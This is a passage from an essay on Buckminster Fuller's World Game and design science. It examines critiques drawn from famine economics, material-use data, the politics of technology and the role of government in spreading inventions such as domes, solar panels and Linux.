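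*World Game report* (Fuller, Schlossberg and Gildesgame, 1969) records the first playing of the World Game, at the New York Studio School, an art school, from 12 June to 31 July 1969. Twenty-six people played, and Fuller began by talking for about fifty hours. The object was to find moves by which everyone would win. Fuller contrasted this with the zero-sum games of military planners, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses.

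Mother Earth News, a magazine about self-sufficient living, described the procedure in 1970 after visiting the game's office in Carbondale. Players first inventory a resource, using sources such as United Nations yearbooks and the Decade documents. They arrange the figures by date to find a trend. Then they choose a strategy and project it into the future, restating the problem if necessary. If the strategy leads to disaster, they have reached a "crisis point" and must look for another strategy.

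Players measured success by a "bare maximum", the most of something that a person could use under the best conditions. For food, they wanted everyone to have access to 3,500 calories a day, the intake of a hard labourer. At first they thought of sending American grain to India. Then they learned that a quarter of India's food already rotted or was eaten by mice, and they sensibly concluded that the country needed electricity first. A player who had looked only at food production would have missed this.

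For electricity, they set the bare maximum at 15,000 kilowatt-hours per person a year, the level they expected Americans to reach in 2000. Supplying it with hydropower alone would have meant damming 3,000 rivers, which they rejected as an ecological disaster. They then found that power stations ran at capacity only half the time, so a grid across time zones could send spare power to wherever it was daytime. Since this would take a lot of metal, they added wind, tidal and solar power. In the final plan, North America would join its grid to Siberia's by 1973, and the rest of the world would follow by 1988. Everyone would then have at least 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year, about what Europeans had in 1970.

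No organization able to carry out the plan endorsed it. The plan would have required the United States and the Soviet Union to depend on each other for power within three years, in the middle of the Cold War. Tom Turner, the game's director of research, said that players could not treat the world as territory divided by fences. That rule let players see efficient solutions, but it also excluded national borders, the main reason nobody had adopted those solutions.

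The World Game was played longest in classrooms and conference halls. Columbia GSAPP's *Buckminster Fuller's World Game* (2015) describes it as "largely speculative and pedagogical" throughout Fuller's life. From 1986 his followers offered a four-hour version, and the World Game Workshop's *brief history* puts the number of players at nearly 250,000, far more people than the Decade reached.

In a 1970 brochure, Fuller wrote that the World Game "demonstrates that the Malthusian Doctrine is fallacious". He said that all of humanity could be an economic success within twenty-five years if the $200 billion a year that countries spent preparing for war went to supporting people instead, and that intelligent amateurs could confirm this in a few weeks of play. The $200 billion came to about $54 for each person on Earth, which was enough to matter when India's yearly income was little more than $100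 a head.

But the players had not strictly tested the claim. They moved markers on maps by hand, and according to the same brochure, their models often had gaps and the game was "not complete". Their flow charts became unreadable with more than a few variables, so they wanted a computer of their own.

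## Objections to design without politics, and the evidence

Critics have doubted that abundance would end deprivation, that designers should decide what everyone needs, and that useful inventions spread without government help. Much of the evidence dates from after Fuller's death, and some of it supports his view.

### Whether plenty ends want

Fuller blamed hunger on scarcity, but the Indian economist Amartya Sen argued that people also starve where there is enough food. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen studied the famines in Bengal in 1943, Ethiopia in 1972–74 and Bangladesh in 1974, and concluded that a sudden drop in the food supply did not explain them. In his account, some people had lost their "entitlement", the food they could lawfully grow, buy, trade for or receive from the state.

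A landless labourer's entitlement depends on his wage and the price of rice. If a day's pay buys three kilograms and the price triples, the same pay buys one, even if the granaries are as full as before. If a flood then stops work in the fields, he can buy nothing. In 1974, floods in Bangladesh put labourers out of work while the price of rice soared. Sen, quoted by Elahi in the Bangladesh Journal of Agricultural Economics, wrote that the country's output and supply figures pointed "precisely in the opposite direction" from a shortage.

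The Bengal famine, which killed two to three million people, is more disputed. Sen thought that wartime speculation had turned a small shortfall into a disastrous drop in the rice that reached the market. Bowbrick replies that Sen's figures do not match his sources, and that Sen's theory is more likely to cause famines than to cure them. A government that wrongly blamed hoarders might fail to import grain. But the objection to Fuller does not depend on who is right about Bengal, because it requires only the conclusion of *Famines and Economics* that a fall in total supply is one of several causes of famine.

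The same problem shows up in ordinary hunger. According to FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023*, from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, the world's food supply rose from 2,825 calories per person a day in 2010 to 3,016 in 2023. Yet FAO's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) estimates that 645 million people went hungry in 2025, and that about 2.7 billion could not afford a healthy diet. The hungry made up 7.8 per cent of humanity. If each of them lacked 500 calories a day, which is probably too high a guess, the total shortfall, spread over everyone on Earth, would be:

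500 × 0.078 = 39 calories per person a day

That is 1.3 per cent of the supply. The increase in supply since 2010 was 191 calories, nearly five times as much, and it did not end hunger.

People throw away some of the 3,016 calories, so the real margin is smaller. The UN Statistics Division's *Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* estimates that shops, restaurants and households waste 19 per cent of the food available to consumers. If they waste the same share of calories, about 2,440 remain, only a little more than an average person needs. But farmers feed 35 per cent of the world's cereals to animals, so people could have more food without a larger harvest.

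Fuller could answer that his definition of design science covered storing and delivering things as well as making them. This answer works best for Africa. Its food supply, 2,556 calories per person a day, has barely changed since 2010, and the United Nations counts some 309 million hungry people there, more than on any other continent. Sub-Saharan Africa also loses 23 per cent of its food between the harvest and the shops, against 10 per cent in Europe and North America. Cutting the loss to 10 per cent would deliver 90 units of food from every 100 harvested instead of 77, an increase of 17 per cent. Better grain stores, roads and refrigerators would reduce the loss, and Fuller's designers were supposed to provide such things.

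More than half of the world's hungry live outside Africa, most of them in Asia, where the food supply averages 2,991 calories per person per day. They need money more than a bigger harvest. When drought ruined crops in the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the state government hired millions of people for public works. Their wages let them buy food from elsewhere, and the state escaped famine. A cleaner test would compare districts with equally bad harvests, some with relief wages and some without. If people ate equally well in both, Fuller's emphasis on supply would look much stronger.

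### More with less, and more in total

Fuller's promise of plenty also relied on ephemeralization. Engineers have certainly made many things lighter, but the world's total use of materials depends on more than weight:

total material = people × services per person × material per service

If designers halve the material in each service while the population doubles and each person uses three times as many services, total material use triples. Better design can contribute to the increase, because a service that takes less material usually costs less, and people then buy more of it.

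The world's annual use of materials more than tripled from 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to 106 billion by the time of *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, a report by the International Resource Panel, an expert group hosted by the UN Environment Programme. Daily use per person rose from 23 to 39 kilograms, so population growth accounts for only part of the increase.

Researchers disagree about the recent trend in material use. Schandl, Marcos‐Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Global material flows and resource productivity*, found that extraction had been slowing since about 2014 and that the world had long been getting more economic output from each tonne, which is what Fuller meant by ephemeralization. The UN Environment Programme's newer figures, which the UN Statistics Division published in 2026, are less encouraging. They show that use rose 25 per cent, from 92.1 billion tonnes in 2015 to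 115.1 billion in 2022. The world economy grew by only about a fifth in those years, so on these figures output per tonne fell slightly.

Fuller has a good reply here. He wanted poor people to have more pipes, roofs and power lines, and those take material. Counting everything that goes into the goods people use, wherever it comes from, low-income countries used 3.1 tonnes per person in 2022 and high-income countries 23.3. The world average was about 14.4, so giving everyone a rich country's way of life from the present total would require:

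23.3 ÷ 14.4 = 1.6 times as much service from each tonne

That is much less than the tripling Fuller asked for in 1965. It also seems possible, since upper-middle-income countries already use slightly more material per person than rich ones but live less comfortably. Much of that material goes into new buildings and roads, which last for decades.

Holding total resource use steady would still leave a great deal of damage. The International Resource Panel attributes more than 60 per cent of planet-warming emissions to extracting and processing resources. Chu (2014) argues in *R. Buckminster Fuller's Model of Nature* that Fuller largely chose to sidestep the environmental debate of his day. He did write about pollution, but mostly as a waste of useful chemicals. He noted, for example, that the world's chimneys emitted about as much sulphur each year as industry mined. That approach works for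 sulphur, which a factory can collect and sell. But almost nobody wants to buy the carbon dioxide from a power station, so a government has to tax it, ban it or pay someone to capture it.

The panel's remedies are political too. It expects extraction to grow by 60 per cent by 2060, and thinks that taxes, regulation and changes to subsidies could cut that growth by a third. Fuller would have a strong case against the panel if a rich country's material use, including imports, fell steadily without such measures. High-income countries have come closest. Their use rose only 3.4 per cent from 2015 to 2022, but that figure leaves out the materials used abroad to make their imports, which would add nearly a quarter to their 2022 total.

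### Who decides what to design for

Anker charges that Fuller wanted designers to rule. He quotes Fuller's forecast, in *Earth, Inc.* (1973), that architects and designers would "take over and successfully operate" Spaceship Earth. In Anker's reading, Fuller took his model of government from the Navy, and his followers were so loyal to him as their captain that they hardly criticized him.

Comparing the Earth to a ship obscures the fact that its people have not agreed on where to go. A captain chooses the route, but the navy or the shipowner has usually chosen the port. A designer who chooses a goal for everyone on Earth is doing a politician's work without having to win an election.

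"Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), by the American political theorist Langdon Winner, is the best-known argument that designs settle political questions. It is about technology in general and is not aimed at Fuller. One of Winner's examples is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It made harvesting cheaper, but only large farms could afford its price of more than $50,000. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600, while production rose. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this, but in solving a technical problem, the researchers also helped decide who could make a living from tomatoes.

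Fuller's defenders can reply that people are free to refuse an artifact such as a dome, whereas they must obey a law even if they voted against it. Anyone may also design something better. The history of the dome supports this reply quite well. Caleb Crain (2008), in the London Review of Books, describes how art students who had heard Fuller lecture in 1965 started Drop City, a settlement of domes in Colorado, and made some of them from the tops and doors of cars. They didn't need permission from Fuller's captains. People also felt free to give domes up. By 1973 the counterculture's experts on shelter were advising against them, and in 1994 Stewart Brand, who had founded the Whole Earth Catalog, called them "a massive, total failure".

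Growers could refuse the tomato harvester too, but refusing it did not protect a small grower from the lower prices of neighbours who accepted it. Some of Fuller's own plans also left little room for refusal. In the late 1920s he suggested that airships deliver his tower houses and, to save time, drop bombs to blast the holes for their foundations. The bombing would have affected the buyer's neighbours as well, and they would have wanted a vote on it.

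The claim that "anyone may design" is also less true than it sounds. In a letter to the London Review of Books defending Fuller, a reader, Paul Taylor, insisted that domes required precision manufacture that only industrial machine tools could provide. If so, anyone can design a dome on paper, but mainly people with a factory can produce one.

Designers disagree about goals as well. In *Small Is Beautiful* (1973), the economist E. F. Schumacher observed that efficient machines from rich countries sometimes put people in poor countries out of work. He preferred cheap, simple tools that would let everyone produce something, even if a few people with better machines could produce more. Steve Baer, who had built domes at Drop City, rejected solar cells as anti-democratic because they were so complex. Fuller saw no special merit in making things by hand. All three wanted technology to serve ordinary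 people, but measuring output could not settle how much production to give up for more jobs.

Fuller believed that well-informed people would come to agree on such questions. His followers could have tested this with the World Game by giving the same data to separate groups of players from rich and poor countries and comparing their plans. Similar plans would have supported his view. If the groups had agreed on the facts but chosen different plans, they would have needed a way to decide between the plans, such as a vote.

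Critics also complained that Fuller's ideas drew young people away from politics. According to Anker, the journalist James Ridgeway reported in *The Politics of Ecology* (1970) that activists on the left thought the design revolution and ecological reasoning were "paralyzing" the counterculture. Brand's conduct lends this some support. He gave away part of the Whole Earth Catalog's profits, but he preferred to give to people trying new ways of living, and Crain says he did not believe in funding environmental efforts to block or stop things. However, the complaint does not describe the whole movement well. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and that December Congress passed a far stronger Clean Air Act.

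### Whether artifacts spread without political decisions

Fuller expected good designs to spread because people could see that they worked, but his own often spread because a government bought them. During the Second World War, factories mass-produced hundreds of his Dymaxion Deployment Units, small metal shelters that used the sun's heat to drive cooling air through them. The buyers used them for military purposes. Later, the US Air Force bought domes to protect Arctic radar stations built to detect Soviet bombers, and the Navy had domes that helicopters could lift ashore from an aircraft carrier.

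In 1956 the US Department of Commerce used one of Fuller's domes as its pavilion at a trade fair in Kabul. The dome arrived in a single plane, and untrained local people put it up in forty-eight hours under the direction of one engineer. The Soviet Union and China had worked on their pavilions for weeks. The dome was the most popular building at the fair and a good demonstration of doing more with less. But the US government paid for it to compete with the Soviet Union, and Fuller hoped his designs would make that kind of competition obsolete.

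Fuller could say that these sales prove his point, since officials chose the best product for the job and no parliament had to reform anything. He also had private customers, such as the Ford Motor Company, which bought one of the first large domes to roof a courtyard at its headquarters in Michigan. The dome leaked, and in 1962 it caught fire during repairs and burned down. But buyers with money decided which of his inventions succeeded. An air force could order a hundred radar domes, while the house that Fuller cared about most remained a prototype because people without decent homes couldn't afford to order it. Somebody else had to pay on their behalf, and that is usually a political decision.

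The history of energy in the United States helps separate the effects of design, prices and law. The price of oil had quadrupled by January 1974, which led Americans to take up solar panels, windmills and smaller cars. In 1976 a housing cooperative in New York put a windmill on its roof, but it had to win a lawsuit before the electricity company would buy its spare power. When oil became cheap again in the 1980s, many of these inventions fell out of use. Cars kept becoming more fuel-efficient, though, because Congress had required it in 1975. According to Crain, the average rose from 13.8 miles per gallon in 1974 to 27.5 in 1989.

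Solar power is a better example for Fuller. In 2008 its electricity cost about four times as much as coal power. The price of panels has since fallen by more than 90%, and in 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of them, largely for households, farms and businesses that wanted an alternative to expensive, unreliable grid electricity. Most of these buyers were acting in their own interest, as Fuller said people would. But the panels were cheap partly because Germany had created a market by guaranteeing a high price for solar electricity from 2000, and because Chinese authorities had backed the factories. An invention may therefore need political help early on and very little later. Governments can also help its rivals. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Responsible consumption and production*, fossil fuel subsidies came to $921 billion in 2024, and they reduce the benefit of buying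 anything that saves fuel.

Towards the end of his life, Fuller blamed corporate power, rather than a lack of good designs, for the world's problems. In *Critical Path* he wrote that the Earth was "moving ever deeper into crisis", and he had given up his 1975 hope of seeing it on course by 1985. In *Grunch of Giants* (1983) he described an invisible conglomerate that he thought controlled the world's economy, and named it GRUNCH, for "Gross Universe Cash Heist". Anker dismisses this as a conspiracy theory. But the argument that large companies can hold back products that threaten their profits does not depend on a conspiracy.

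If Fuller was right, though, his case against politics is weaker. Companies get their legal powers from governments, which charter them, enforce their contracts and can break them up. Fuller benefited from such powers himself. His patent on the dome, which was soon earning more than $1 million a year, gave him a government-backed right to stop others from copying it. Yet, as Crain points out, the German lens maker Zeiss had already built much the same kind of dome in Jena in the 1920s.

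Some of Fuller's admirers answer that nobody has tried his revolution yet. *Revolution By Design* (2025), a World Game blog post, concedes that it never happened but adds that Fuller never promised it would. He forecast success for all within twenty-five years if countries redirected their military spending, and said politics would be obsolete by 2000 only if designers were in charge. But meeting either condition would have taken a political decision. The post says that humanity never committed to the design revolution the way some people committed to putting a man on the Moon, a comparison Fuller also used. The Moon landing is an awkward model for change without politics, because a president proposed it and Congress paid for it. In 1966, NASA's budget took more than 4 per cent of all federal spending.

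A better example in the post is open-source software, which volunteers and companies write together and anyone may use, copy and alter. The Linux operating system began as a student's project and now runs most of the world's web servers, without its developers having had to win an election. It comes closer to a revolution by design than anything Fuller built. But as the post points out, it also took engineers who were willing to act as lawyers. They wrote licences, enforceable under copyright law, that require anyone who distributes an altered version to share it on the same terms. Software is also unusually easy to give away because copying it costs almost nothing, whereas each additional house costs nearly as much to build as the first.

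Other followers of Fuller have kept his method but changed its scope. In *Design Science*, Medard Gabel, who worked with him on the World Game, defines design science as a way of solving society's problems by applying scientific principles comprehensively and in advance. Gabel's workshops have trained people in it since 2005, often at the United Nations, and a new edition of his primer appeared in 2025. The Design Science Lab's *Design Science/Global Solutions Lab Resources* lists the subjects participants have designed solutions for, including food, water and clean energy, but also governance, human rights and fair economic systems. Fuller had left government, law and economics off his own list of subjects for design students.
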